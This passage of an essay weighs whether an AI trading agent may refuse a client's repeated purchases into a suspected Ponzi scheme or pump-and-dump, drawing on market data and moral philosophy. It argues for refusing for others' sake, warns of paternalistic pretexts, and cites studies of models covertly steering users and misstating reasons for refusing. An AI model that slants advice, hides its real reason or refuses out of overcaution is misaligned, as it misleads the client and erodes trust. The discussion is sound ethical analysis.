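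### Purchases on a schedule

A standing instruction makes the buyer's demand predictable. On a public blockchain, anyone can see that the same wallet has bought $1,000 of a token on the first of every month for a year. An insider planning to sell 100,000 tokens on the 31st could wait a day and collect the extra $174.

An insider would gain little by waiting for one wallet to buy before selling, but much more by waiting for a hundred people's agents to buy on the same morning. In the small pool, their combined $100,000 would raise the price to $0.40, and the insider's 100,000 tokens would then sell for about $33,300 instead of $9,100.

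It is harder to tell how often insiders take advantage of this. Mongardini and Mei detected pump-and-dumps by looking for sudden surges in trading, so their method would miss an insider who sold a little into each month's regular purchases.

One recent case suggests that sellers value well-timed buy orders. Shares in Dreamland, a Hong Kong event company, rose more than tenfold in May 2026 amid promotion on social media. Around the same time, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, someone used a financial adviser's compromised login to access three clients' accounts and try to buy about $22.9 million of the shares. A Hong Kong investment fund was selling about $17.7 million of them. If the buying and selling were connected, somebody broke into the accounts to create buyers for the fund's shares. The broker appears to have cancelled all the unauthorised purchases.

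### How common is manipulation?

Mongardini and Mei collected data on 34,988 meme coins in October 2024 and followed the prices of about 20,000 of them for three months. In that time 707 tokens more than doubled in price, and they report that 584 of those (82.6 per cent) showed at least one sign of manipulation.

Some signs are much stronger than others. The most common, found in 359 tokens, was that the ten largest holders owned more than 30 per cent of the supply, which makes manipulation easier but isn't itself manipulation. Wash trading appeared in 282 tokens and small purchases that sharply raised the price in 40, with 11 tokens showing both. Counting only tokens with suspicious trading still leaves 311, or 44 per cent. The other 273 had only concentrated ownership or a similar warning sign, such as code that stops buyers from selling.

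Mongardini and Mei then looked for pump-and-dumps among the 707 tokens, using prices up to March 2025. They counted a case if the price rose by more than 50 per cent within a day on a surge of trading, then fell by more than 30 per cent as trading dropped sharply. They found 91 cases across 60 tokens, with a median rise of 144 per cent and a median fall of 56 per cent. Of the 60 tokens, 37 had earlier shown wash trading or the small purchases that inflate a price.

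This test uses prices and volume and doesn't identify who sold, so a short-lived craze with no fraud behind it could count as a pump. The thresholds are also strict enough that a pump that took a week would be missed. The tokens are the 3 or 4 per cent that rose most, so the figures are weak evidence about the rest.

Researchers have also studied organised crypto pumps, whose participants coordinate mainly on Telegram and Discord. Mongardini and Mei cite a study by Xu and Livshits that identified more than 300 such pumps, and other studies that found organisers earned average returns of 65 per cent, mostly at other investors' expense.

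### Who buys into stock pump-and-dumps?

*Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (Leuz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) examined 470 pump-and-dump schemes and the trading records of more than 110,000 clients of a major German bank. Nearly 8 per cent of active investors had bought into at least one scheme, and they lost nearly 30 per cent on average. Losses at China Liberal Education were near-total, so presumably many of the investors in the study sold before the price reached the bottom or chose shares that fell less.

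Not all the buyers were duped. Leuz and colleagues distinguish several types, including speculating day traders, whom they do not regard as victims. Whether these traders consented to their losses is a moral question, but the records show that some buyers behave like the buyer who expects to sell in time.

Hackethal, a finance professor in Frankfurt who co-wrote the study, argues that people who deliberately buy heavily promoted stocks also lose money on average, damage the integrity of the market and create incentives for further fraud. An insider gets the same price from a speculator who knows the stock is being pumped up as from a pensioner who believes the promotion, and either sale makes it more worthwhile to run another scheme.

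### Gains and losses on the $TRUMP coin

According to the blockchain analytics firm Nansen, about 1.48 million wallets had bought the $TRUMP coin by the end of June 2026, and 988,905 of them had lost a combined $3.81 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost a collective*). The other 492,285 had gained $4.04 billion (The Block, 2026, *Nearly 1 million wallets are down $3.81 billion on Trump's memecoin*). The average losing wallet was therefore down about $3,900 and the average winning wallet up about $8,200, though one person can have several wallets.

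Most of the gains went to people who bought in the first few hours for less than $1. The price was near $75 two days after the launch and below $2 by July 2026.

On these figures, buyers as a group were ahead by about $236 million. This is odd because trading only moves money from one person to another, and Trump reported $636 million of income from the coin in 2025. Some of the buyers' gains may still be on paper, as some of their losses are. The figures may also leave out people who bought through an exchange, where individual trades often don't appear on the blockchain.

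Early buyers did well and late buyers did badly, as in a pump-and-dump, but this pattern alone doesn't prove fraud. Any asset whose price shoots up and then collapses produces much the same pattern, including shares in an honest drug company whose main product fails its trial. The early buyers weren't all insiders either, since anyone who saw Trump's first post could have bought within hours. To establish fraud, investigators would need evidence of deception, such as secret holdings or faked trades.

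## Does one buyer's money make a moral difference to the other victims?

The buyer can make a decent case that his purchases don't concern anyone else. Goliath Ventures took in at least $425 million, so a $1,000 deposit was at most one part in 425,000 of the total. If he stops buying, somebody else will buy. He is also the first person to lose his $1,000, and he has heard the warning and wants to continue.

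His own loss doesn't show that nobody else loses. Someone who gives a burglar $1,000 for tools loses money, and so do the people whose houses the burglar then breaks into. The other two points are harder to answer, and philosophers have argued about them for decades, mostly when discussing voting, pollution and buying meat.

### If he doesn't buy, will somebody else?

"Somebody else will do it" is a good excuse when the act can be done only once. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he could save either one person's life or another person's arm, and that someone else will certainly save the life if he doesn't. He should save the arm. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) mentions a less comfortable example from Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is offered a job in chemical weapons research, and a less scrupulous candidate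 will take it if he refuses.

When a buyer stops putting money into a Ponzi scheme, nobody replaces him unless the operators have capped the fund and keep a waiting list. Someone else can step in when there is only one job to fill or one life to save, but a Ponzi scheme takes everybody's money. The investor who turns up next week would have come anyway, and his deposit is added to whatever the buyer puts in.

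The excuse is stronger in a market, where an insider has a fixed number of tokens to sell. If the buyer doesn't buy them, somebody else may, though usually at a slightly lower price. In the small trading pool described earlier, an insider who sells 100,000 tokens gets $174 less without the buyer's $1,000. Someone else attracted by the lower price might make up some of that loss.

The agent is easier to replace than the buyer. If it refuses, the buyer can log in and place the order himself, and the fraud gets the money anyway. Nefsky treats cases like George's as a separate problem, that of explaining why anyone should avoid being a cause of harm that will happen regardless. An answer has to appeal to something like complicity.

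### Many small losses

In Parfit's best-known reply to "my contribution is too small to matter", a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour it into a cart, and somebody will take the water to the men and divide it equally among them. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. If unnoticeable effects don't count, nobody has a reason to add a pint once the cart holds a little water, which is absurd.

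Parfit also has a crueler version, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that adds an unnoticeable amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. Once all the torturers have pressed, the victims are in agony.

A fraud can spread losses just as thinly. If a purchase costs Goliath's 1,300 investors $1,000 between them, each loses 77 cents. The average investor had put in more than $300,000, so nobody would notice, but together they would be $1,000 poorer. Money is an easier case than pain. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, but people can obviously lose 77 cents without noticing.

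The buyer's responsibility depends on the difference between what happens if he buys and what happens if he doesn't. In the earlier cash-flow example, that comparison gave anything from a $19,000 loss to a $600 gain for other investors, depending on how fast the scheme was failing. Another method is to assign him a share of the total loss. Goliath's investors lost at least $250 million of the $425 million they put in, so his share for $1,000 would be about $590. Parfit rejects this method. In his example, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person could either join them or save ten others alone. If he joins, his share is twenty lives, so he seems to do more good on the platform, but the four could have saved the miners without him, and the ten others die.

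Sometimes one person's act changes nothing. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. He first held that each acts wrongly because together they kill him. Parfit (1988), in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, took back this appeal to combined effects, writing that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He now wanted to judge an act by its possible effects, each weighted by its probability.

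### A small chance of a large effect

Kagan applies the same idea to shopping. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers don't affect his orders, but one in 25 causes him to order 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order therefore causes him to order, on average, 1/25 × 25 = 1 extra chicken.

A Ponzi scheme that pays its investors monthly works much the same way. Suppose the scheme from the cash-flow example, which loses $100,000 a day, or $3 million in a 30-day month, closes at the start of the first month it can't fully cover. If it has $7.4 million, it can cover two months with $1.4 million left over. Another $1,000 makes no difference, since $7,401,000 also covers two months. A $1,000 deposit matters only if the leftover cash was within $1,000 of covering a third month.

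If that leftover sum is equally likely to be anything up to $3 million, a $1,000 deposit has a 1 in 3,000 chance of keeping the scheme running for another month. If it does, other people pay in $27 million during that month. On average, the deposit therefore lets the scheme collect $27 million ÷ 3,000 = $9,000 from others. This is the same amount as in the earlier version, where $1,000 was certain to keep the scheme running for 14 more minutes. In general, a deposit of *D* dollars has a *D*/*M* chance of keeping the scheme running for another month, where *M* is the monthly shortfall.

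Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that this kind of calculation usually goes wrong in real markets. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that buying one shirt leads, on average, to about one more being printed. But anyone who knows Richard's sales figures can see that one more sale is very unlikely to take him past 18,000, so the expected effect is almost zero. Budolfson thinks that the markets for meat, electricity and many other goods have similar slack, so a single customer's choice is unlikely to change production.

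A Ponzi scheme with $500 million in the bank is much like Richard's shirt business in Budolfson's example, except that its cash carries over from month to month, while Richard's unsold shirts fall apart at the end of each month. If the scheme doesn't need the buyer's $1,000 this month, it still has the money next month. Sooner or later it will run short, so a large reserve only delays the deposit's effect.

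Budolfson's objection does succeed if something else uses up the money or ends the scheme, for example if insiders pocket any spare cash or the police have already set a date for the arrests. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that the best arguments that one person's choice has no effect often apply to the whole group as well. If the arrests will happen on 1 March regardless, the scheme won't last longer however many buyers keep paying.

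In a token pool, the program changes the price after every purchase, but on a stock exchange a small purchase often leaves the price unchanged. Suppose sellers are offering 5,000 shares at $7.30. The buyer's $1,000 takes 137 of them, and the price moves only if he takes the last one, about a 1 in 36 chance. Professional traders may also fill his order from shares they already own. On the day CTRL Group's shares soared, the suspicious accounts supplied at most about one in forty of the shares bought, so on average at most about $25 of a $1,000 purchase went to them. With so many other buyers, the accounts would probably have sold those shares anyway, at nearly the same price.

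A Ponzi deposit can therefore do other people about as much expected harm as the simple calculation suggests, or more if it helps recruitment. Buying a heavily traded stock does them hardly any harm. Buying a thinly traded token has an easily measured effect on the insiders' takings, but most of what they gain comes from the buyer himself. Other people lose mainly if the purchase persuades them to buy.

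### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues instead that an act can help bring something about even if it makes no difference by itself, as long as its contribution isn't superfluous.

Her 2023 paper has a good example of a superfluous contribution. Two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and a third has only a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars. With the quarter, they still buy only three, so the quarter does nothing for the hikers.

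Nefsky distinguishes between open cases, in which the outcome still depends on what people do, and closed cases, in which it is already settled. A Ponzi scheme is usually open while it is short of cash and the authorities have no fixed date for closing it. A deposit may then help the fraud continue even though nobody can identify the payment it covered.

A pump-and-dump is open while the insiders still have shares to sell. Once they have sold out, a purchase can't help them. Someone who bought shares in China Liberal Education at $0.14, after the crash, was probably buying from a victim, who got rid of them by selling. If the insiders have sold out and aren't about to start again, it is hard to see how the purchase harms anyone but the buyer.

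This test is easier to apply than the arithmetic because the agent doesn't need to see the scheme's accounts. But it shows only that a purchase could help the fraud. If the buyer has a strong claim to have his order carried out, the agent also needs some idea of how much the purchase would help.

### Complicity

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits and you contribute to. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) sets out an account by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On this account, you are complicit if you act voluntarily, your act contributes to the wrong, and you believed, or should have believed, both that it was a wrong and that you were contributing to it. Your contribution counts even if it wasn't decisive, as long as it could have been had events gone slightly differently.

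In Katz's example, Carla knowingly buys a slave-made dress from a huge chain store. A million other people buy these dresses each year, and ten thousand buyers would be enough to keep the store selling them. Carla is only slightly complicit. Lepora and Goodin judge how wrong an act of complicity is by multiplying the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution. The contribution shrinks as more people contribute and as more choices come between the act and the wrong.

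Budolfson doubts that Carla supports the wrongdoers at all by buying a dress, because the long supply chain keeps one sale from changing their revenue. This reason for doubt is weaker in a Ponzi scheme, where a deposit goes straight into the operators' account, than in a stock market, where the money may go to an unrelated seller.

On Christopher Kutz's account, which Katz also discusses, people act together if they have roughly the same goal in mind and each does something meant to contribute to it. Each then shares responsibility for the result, even if his own part made no difference. Kutz's example is the bomber crews who attacked Dresden in the Second World War. An airman who hated the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonourable discharge would still have taken part. Katz thinks Carla doesn't take part in this sense, because she wants a dress and has no interest in helping the store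 make a profit.

Nefsky objects that doing something useless to a project isn't doing one's part in it. She imagines a villain flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A rescuer who gets into the water raises the level very slightly but is obviously not taking part in the murder. So complicity may not require making a measurable difference, but it does seem to require some possibility of helping the wrongdoing.

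The buyer who purchases to prop up the asset is the most complicit of the three kinds. He believes the evidence of fraud and, like the insiders, is trying to keep the price up or the payments going. He may hate the insiders and only want his $12,000 back, but on Kutz's account that doesn't excuse him. Some philosophers think people act together only if they know about each other, and he and the insiders may not, but he is still deliberately helping the fraud.

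The buyer who expects to sell in time is less complicit in the insiders' fraud than the buyer who props up the price. He knows about the fraud and puts money into it, but he isn't trying to help the insiders. However, his plan works only if the fraud lasts until he sells and somebody else takes the loss. When he sells, he does some of the harm himself, and that could be worse than the other buyer's complicity.

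The buyer who disbelieves the evidence is the least complicit, although his $1,000 is worth as much to the insiders as anyone's. How far his disbelief excuses him depends on whether he should have believed the evidence. He has little to answer for if he dismissed a rumour, and more if he dismissed a detailed analysis and a regulator's complaint, though the DEBT Box case shows that doubting a complaint isn't always foolish.

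The buyer's disbelief doesn't excuse the agent, which has read the evidence and warned him. A human broker in the agent's position could be more to blame for the purchase than the client who ordered it. It's less clear whether software can be complicit, but the firm that runs it can be.

Whether someone should avoid being slightly complicit may depend on what they would have to give up. Katz thinks that Carla should buy a fairly made dress if it costs the same as a slave-made one. But if it costs three times as much, and she is on a tight budget and buying for her daughter's first day at school, buying the slave-made dress may not be wrong all things considered. The buyer in a suspected fraud is in an unusual position because, if the evidence is right, stopping saves him $1,000 a month. Even a weak moral reason to stop therefore has very little against it. He has something to lose by stopping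 only if he hopes to recover his earlier money or sell at a profit, and any such gain would come at other people's expense. A buyer who doesn't believe the evidence, however, thinks that by stopping he would give up a good investment.

In Katz's own view, knowingly making a tiny contribution can conflict with a person's values and show disregard for the victims, but that disregard is closer to an offence than to a clear moral wrong.

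### Money that goes to earlier victims

The operators of a Ponzi scheme hand much of the money they take to other investors. Goss (2023), in *Milestones in the Judicial Evolution of Ponzi Clawbacks*, describes Ponzi investors generally as "both innocent victims and unwitting accomplices". When the scheme collapses, most of them have lost money overall. If the buyer's $1,000 helps a retired couple get some of their savings back, that surely does some good.

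The trouble is that the rest of their money comes from other people. In the scheme that loses $100,000 a day, the buyer's deposit lets the operators pay $8,000 to earlier investors, but the operators also take $9,000 from others, who believe they are investing and haven't agreed to compensate the couple. The buyer could help earlier victims by giving them the $1,000 directly, and then nobody else would have to pay.

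The payments also go to whoever asks first, including some people who are already net winners. Goss notes, though, that clawbacks may later partly even out the losses.

Whether a gain to one victim can cancel a loss to another depends on one's moral theory. Parfit compares acts by adding up everyone's benefits and subtracting everyone's losses. Kagan points out that many people reject this method when it means harming someone for the greater good. They would probably say that each person who pays in during the extra 14 minutes has a complaint, whatever the couple receives.

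The objection to buying is much weaker during a run, on either view. In the earlier example, $1,000 covered about 17 seconds. In that time, other people would pay in only about $40, while earlier investors would receive about $1,000.

A regulator has just sued the people who run the product in the example, so it may well be in this position. If so, the thirteenth purchase could do less harm to others than the sixth did. But operators in trouble often stop paying withdrawals while still accepting deposits. New deposits then go to the insiders or stay in the account until a receiver finds them.

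### Buyers who know the game

Some people who buy a pumped-up stock know that it is being pumped up, like the speculating day traders in the German study. If one of them overpays for the buyer's shares, he has little ground for complaint, because he was hoping to sell overpriced shares to somebody else.

If everyone in the market were like that, a pumped-up token would be much like a poker game, and an agent would have little reason to refuse on other people's behalf. But the buyer can't choose who trades with him or who sees the price rise. Suppose that all the later buyers would lose the same amount, and three-quarters of them know the token is being pumped. Their consent cuts the harm the agent should worry about by three-quarters, but the rest falls on people who believed the promotion.

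Even a knowing speculator, who accepts that the price may crash, hasn't necessarily agreed that hidden code will stop him from selling. He also can't consent for the person he plans to sell to. Similarly, a Ponzi investor who knows that it's a fraud and hopes to get out early can't consent for the people whose deposits pay his profit.

### Harm outside the scheme

A large fraud can hurt people who never put money into it. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, studied what happened to other investment advisers after Madoff's arrest. They collected his clients' names and addresses from court documents, ending up with 10,276 names after cleaning. They compared advisers in areas with many victims to advisers in areas with few, before and after December 2008. They left out advisers alleged to have invested with Madoff, so the 3,951 firms in the sample had no known part in the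 fraud.

Advisers whose clients lived in areas with one standard deviation more victims per head lost an extra 4.9 per cent of the assets they managed. Gurun and colleagues put the withdrawals across all advisers at about $363 billion, and the victims' own losses could explain less than 5 per cent of that. At least 27 per cent of the money went into banks. The more exposed advisers were over 40 per cent more likely to close. The withdrawals had not reversed four years later.

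Madoff's clients were older and richer than average, and the fraud came out during the financial crisis, so they might have withdrawn their money anyway. But Gurun and colleagues found similar results when they compared areas matched for age, income, wealth and religion, and the two groups of advisers had followed similar paths beforehand. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing. The $363 billion is less certain, because it extends the estimate to the whole industry. The figure also measures money moved rather than money lost. For example, somebody who switched to a bank account in 2009 kept his savings but missed a year in which American shares returned 28 per cent.

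In poorer places, the damage can be more direct. In November 2008 the Colombian authorities shut down a network of Ponzi schemes in which hundreds of thousands of people had invested. In *Economic shocks and crime* (2016), Cortés, Santamaría and Vargas found that shoplifting and robbery then rose in the affected districts compared with others, while grand larceny and most violent crime did not. A draft of the study, *Income Shocks and Crime* (2013), used monthly crime figures and matched affected municipalities with similar ones. Cortés and colleagues found the increase only where courts and policing were fairly weak and people had little access to small loans. That fits the idea that some people who had lost their savings stole to get by.

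All of this happened after the schemes had ended. The buyer can fairly reply that every Ponzi scheme ends, and that the shock would come whether or not he bought again. The harm is a reason not to buy only if a scheme does more damage by growing larger or lasting longer.

Larger frauds do seem to do more damage, at least if size means the number of victims. People withdrew more money from advisers where more of Madoff's victims lived, and the effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles, which suggests that people reacted to what had happened to their neighbours. In Colombia, larger losses would probably have driven more people to steal. But the authorities shut the Colombian schemes down at about the same time, and the American study covers a single fraud, so neither study can show whether a longer-running scheme does more damage than a short one of the same size.

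Madoff's exposure also shocked investors for reasons unrelated to the number of victims. He had been chairman of the Nasdaq exchange, and the SEC had failed to catch him for years, so investors might reasonably wonder whether their own advisers were frauds too. An extra $1,000 invested with him would not have changed that reaction.

The buyer is already in the scheme, so his next deposit can add victims only by giving the operators more time to recruit. Goliath signed up an average of about 1.2 investors a day. At that rate, a deposit that keeps the scheme running 14 minutes longer adds about one-hundredth of a victim, or one victim for every 80 or so such deposits.

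## Is refusing for the sake of others different from protecting the buyer?

Suppose the agent declines the thirteenth purchase and explains that the money could hurt other investors. The buyer may not believe this, because the agent has just warned him about his own savings and the new reason sounds like an excuse to protect him. If he is right, the agent is overriding his choice for his own good and misstating its reason.

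Philosophers usually start from the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use power against a competent adult's will only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later wrote a book on each kind of harm, *Harm to Others* and *Harm to Self*. For Feinberg, a loss counts as harm only if someone wrongs the person who suffers it, and letting a man take a risk he has freely accepted does not wrong him. On that view, the buyer may risk his own $1,000 once he has heard the warning, but he may not risk the next recruit's savings.

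Mill and Feinberg were mostly concerned with what the law may force people to do, and an agent that declines an order isn't forcing anyone. But people can be paternalistic without using force. According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person acts paternalistically towards another if he interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because he believes it will serve the other's welfare, interests or values. A refusal meant to protect other investors doesn't meet the last condition.

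It is less clear that declining to help counts as interference. Dworkin is unsure whether even a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who might kill himself is interfering with him. Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism, which Spector (2006) sets out and criticises in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*, covers omissions as well as actions, so a refusal can be paternalistic. For her, paternalism means putting your own judgment in place of someone else's, on a matter that is his business, because you think yours is, or is likely to be, better in some respect.

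Shiffrin also has a pair of cases that fit the agent's position well. A and B ask C to help with a deal that is unfair to B, and C refuses. Shiffrin considers the refusal paternalistic if C wants to protect B, but not if C wants no part in A's exploitation of B. B can't tell from the refusal which reason C had.

### Testing the agent's reason

To separate the two reasons, we can suppose that the buyer fully understands the evidence, can easily afford to lose the money and is content to lose it, so the only remaining doubt is about what the purchase might do to other people. If the agent would still refuse, it has a reason that doesn't depend on protecting the buyer; otherwise, protecting him was its only reason.

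The test can also show that the agent is refusing for the buyer's sake. This is the case if it still refuses after the insiders in a pump-and-dump have sold out, when hardly anyone but the buyer can lose from the purchase.

Many agents would refuse in both cases because they care about both the buyer and the other people at risk. Dworkin recognises this problem and wonders whether "only because" is too strict a condition. He mentions a legislature that passes a rule for paternalistic reasons when there are also sufficient non-paternalistic reasons for it. An agent with mixed motives can ask whether its concern for others would be enough reason to refuse by itself. If so, the buyer's consent to his own loss doesn't remove the ground for refusing.

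Protecting the buyer is easiest to tell apart from protecting others when the buyer expects to sell in time. He knows about the fraud and accepts the gamble, so he is already close to the imaginary buyer who doesn't mind losing. If his plan would have worked, an agent that stopped him would cost him a profit and protect only the stranger who would have taken the loss.

The buyer who wants to prop up the asset cares about losing his $12,000, or he would have no reason to support the price. But the test is about the agent's reason for refusing, which would remain even if the buyer were rich and didn't mind the loss. The buyer is asking for help to keep a fraud going, and the agent can't do what he wants without also helping the insiders.

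The case is harder when the buyer doesn't believe the evidence. Other people lose just as much whatever he believes, so the agent still has the same reason to refuse, but he can complain that it prefers its own reading of the evidence to his. On Shiffrin's definition, this is paternalistic only if the matter is the buyer's own business, which doesn't include whether somebody is defrauding strangers.

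The disbelieving buyer is also the one an agent would be most tempted to protect. Dworkin recounts Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he wanted to. The disbelieving buyer is like a man who has been told about the damage and thinks the bridge is fine. An agent could easily persuade itself that he doesn't really know, and keep stopping him.

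### Spotting a pretext

An agent that refuses because buying would harm others should be as reluctant to buy for a millionaire as for a pensioner. It should also become more willing to buy once the insiders have left.

Selling is a more awkward case, because whoever buys a pumped-up token from the client near the top will probably take the loss that he avoids. An agent that refuses to buy the token for the sake of other investors, but readily sells it, seems to be mainly protecting its client. It could reply that he already owns the tokens, and that keeping him from selling them would impose on him much more than declining to buy more. That is a reasonable answer, but the new buyer would probably still lose money.

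There is some evidence that AI models don't always make their reasons clear. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six language models on 220 contested questions. The models could argue strongly for either side with almost no trace of their own opinion, but when a user asked for advice on a decision he presented as his own, they covertly steered him towards their view. These questions had no correct answer, unlike the question of whether a product is a fraud. Still, a model that covertly slants its advice might also slant its explanation of why it is refusing.

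Models can also confuse the two reasons in the other direction. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, found that when a user wanted to hurt somebody else, some models expressed concern for the user, acknowledging his "strong urges" or implying that he might be mentally ill. An AI agent could similarly refuse to buy because of other investors while talking to the buyer as if he were the one who needed help. The buyer would be right to feel patronised, even though the agent had a good reason to refuse.

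The agent should therefore give its actual reason for refusing. If it is concerned about both the buyer and other people, it can tell him that it expects him to lose the money, that risking it is his decision, and that it won't place the order because the purchase may harm others. He can then dispute that reason, perhaps by showing that the insiders have already sold.

### Would the agent have to refuse tobacco shares too?

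The buyer could object that many lawful investments contribute to harm. Smoking kills people, yet the agent will buy him tobacco shares without comment. If harm to others is a reason to refuse, the agent seems to need a moral opinion about every company on the stock market.

Dworkin's discussion of cigarettes gives part of the answer. A government that bans their manufacture to protect smokers interferes with manufacturers for the smokers' benefit. Dworkin still counts this as paternalism, though of an "impure" kind, since smokers who know the risks have consented to them. He contrasts it with stopping a factory from polluting the air, because the people who breathe the air have not consented. An agent that refused to buy tobacco shares for the sake of well-informed smokers would be protecting the smokers, rather than the buyer, from their own choices.

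The recruits to a Ponzi scheme are more like the people breathing the factory's smoke. They believe they are investing, and because the operators lie to them, they cannot agree to what is really happening. Spector objects to Shiffrin that a deal is not normally unfair if both sides have given free and informed consent, so a third person who helps with it has no wrongdoing to avoid. His argument is about contracts without fraud, so it does not excuse someone who helps a fraud find new victims, who have not given that consent.

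But deception can't be the whole answer, because pollution hurts people without anybody lying to them. Coal shares differ from a Ponzi deposit in two other ways. When the agent buys shares on an exchange, the money usually goes to another shareholder, whereas a Ponzi deposit goes straight to the operators. A coal company also sells something people want, under rules that legislators wrote knowing that coal pollutes. An agent that refused to buy its shares would be second-guessing a public decision to allow the business, and no legislature has made such a decision about Ponzi schemes.

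So the agent's reason for refusing is strongest when lies keep the victims from consenting and the buyer's money helps the liars. Buying ordinary tobacco shares doesn't fit that description. Buying new shares in a tobacco company that was hiding how dangerous its cigarettes were, and needed the cash to continue, might fit it rather well, and it doesn't seem absurd for an agent to refuse. A small purchase of a heavily traded stock during a pump fits only partly, because there is plenty of deception but the purchase hardly helps the people responsible.

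### What if the agent is wrong about the fraud?

If the product turns out to be honest, the agent has deprived the buyer of a good investment and protected nobody. We can compare the expected cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the product is a fraud, *H* the loss that one purchase would cause other people if it is, and *C* the profit that the buyer would miss if it isn't. Refusing has the lower expected cost if

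*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

In the earlier Ponzi example, where the scheme was losing $100,000 a day, the buyer's deposit cost other investors $1,000 between them. Suppose that missing one purchase of an honest product would cost him $150, and that the agent puts the probability of fraud at 70 per cent. The expected harm from buying is 0.7 × $1,000 = $700, and the expected cost of refusing is 0.3 × $150 = $45. The agent should refuse, and not only because it is fairly sure. The two costs are equal when

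*p* = *C*/(*H* + *C*),

which is $150/$1,150, or about 13 per cent.

That is a low threshold for refusing, and it depends heavily on *H*. If the purchase would cost other people only $1, as it might with a heavily traded share, the agent would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of the fraud to refuse. During a run on a Ponzi scheme, *H* may be close to zero or even negative, in which case the calculation gives no reason to refuse, even if the fraud is certain. An agent may also owe more to its client than to strangers. If it gives the client's missed profit five times the weight of other people's losses, the threshold in the Ponzi example rises from 13 to 43 per cent.

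The calculation excludes the buyer's own $1,000 because he has agreed to risk it, and including it would reintroduce paternalism. This gives another way to detect when harm to others is a pretext for protecting the buyer. If the probability of fraud is only 10 per cent, the expected harm to others is $100 and the expected missed profit is $135, so the agent should buy. Including the buyer's own potential loss would double the expected harm to $200, and the agent should then refuse. If the agent refuses at 10 per cent, it is probably counting his loss.

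Estimating *p* is harder, as the case of the German payments company Wirecard shows. In early 2019 the *Financial Times* published allegations of accounting trickery in Wirecard's Asian operations. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by banning short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) of Wirecard's stock. GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters* reports that BaFin had never before protected a single company this way. Oman Observer's *Germany bans speculative attacks on Wirecard stock* reported at the time that the European Union's markets authority called the ban "appropriate and proportionate".

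That April, BaFin filed criminal complaints against short sellers and *Financial Times* journalists. Almost two months earlier, an exchange surveillance unit had reviewed more than half the trading in Wirecard's shares and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). Germany's central bank had also told BaFin that financial stability didn't require the ban. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after saying that €1.9 billion of its cash had probably never existed. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists.

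Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022. In September 2026 the presiding judge said no sign had emerged that the company's business with three Asian partner firms was real, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug* reported. Braun says he is innocent and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. The court plans to rule on 14 January 2027, according to LKZ's *Wirecard* (2026). Around 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back (Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026)).

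An agent that followed the authorities in the spring of 2019 would have kept buying, even though they hadn't vouched for Wirecard's accounts. BaFin said its short-selling ban was meant to preserve "market integrity", and its complaints were about alleged manipulation of the share price. The Financial Times had investigated the accounts and was right about them.

Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farmland, had the opposite experience. In July 2018 an anonymous article on the investment website Seeking Alpha alleged that it had made dubious deals with related parties and might become insolvent. Its shares fell 39 per cent in a day. The writer, Quinton Mathews, later conceded that "many of the key statements" were wrong and agreed to pay the company a multiple of his trading profits, according to Reuters' *'I regret any harm:' Short seller compensates target in rare move*. Farmland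 Partners (2022) announced that a court had also ruled for it in a lawsuit investors brought after the allegations.

Farmland's shares took more than two years to recover, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. They traded at around $5 after the article and about $12.50 in June 2021. If an agent had refused to buy $1,000 of them at $5, the buyer would have missed a profit of about $1,500, less whatever he earned on the money elsewhere. With *C* at $1,500 and *H* still at $1,000, the break-even probability rises to 60 per cent. The true break-even probability would have been higher still, because Farmland traded on a national exchange, where a small purchase affects other people very little.

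Mathews had a large financial interest in being believed. Institutional Investor's *Stunning Confessions of a Short Seller* reports that he had bought options that would pay off only if the shares fell sharply soon after he published. His biggest client, a hedge fund called Sabrepoint, had allegedly bet against the company before asking him to research it. Sabrepoint denied any involvement in the article. Because he wrote anonymously, readers could not have known any of this.

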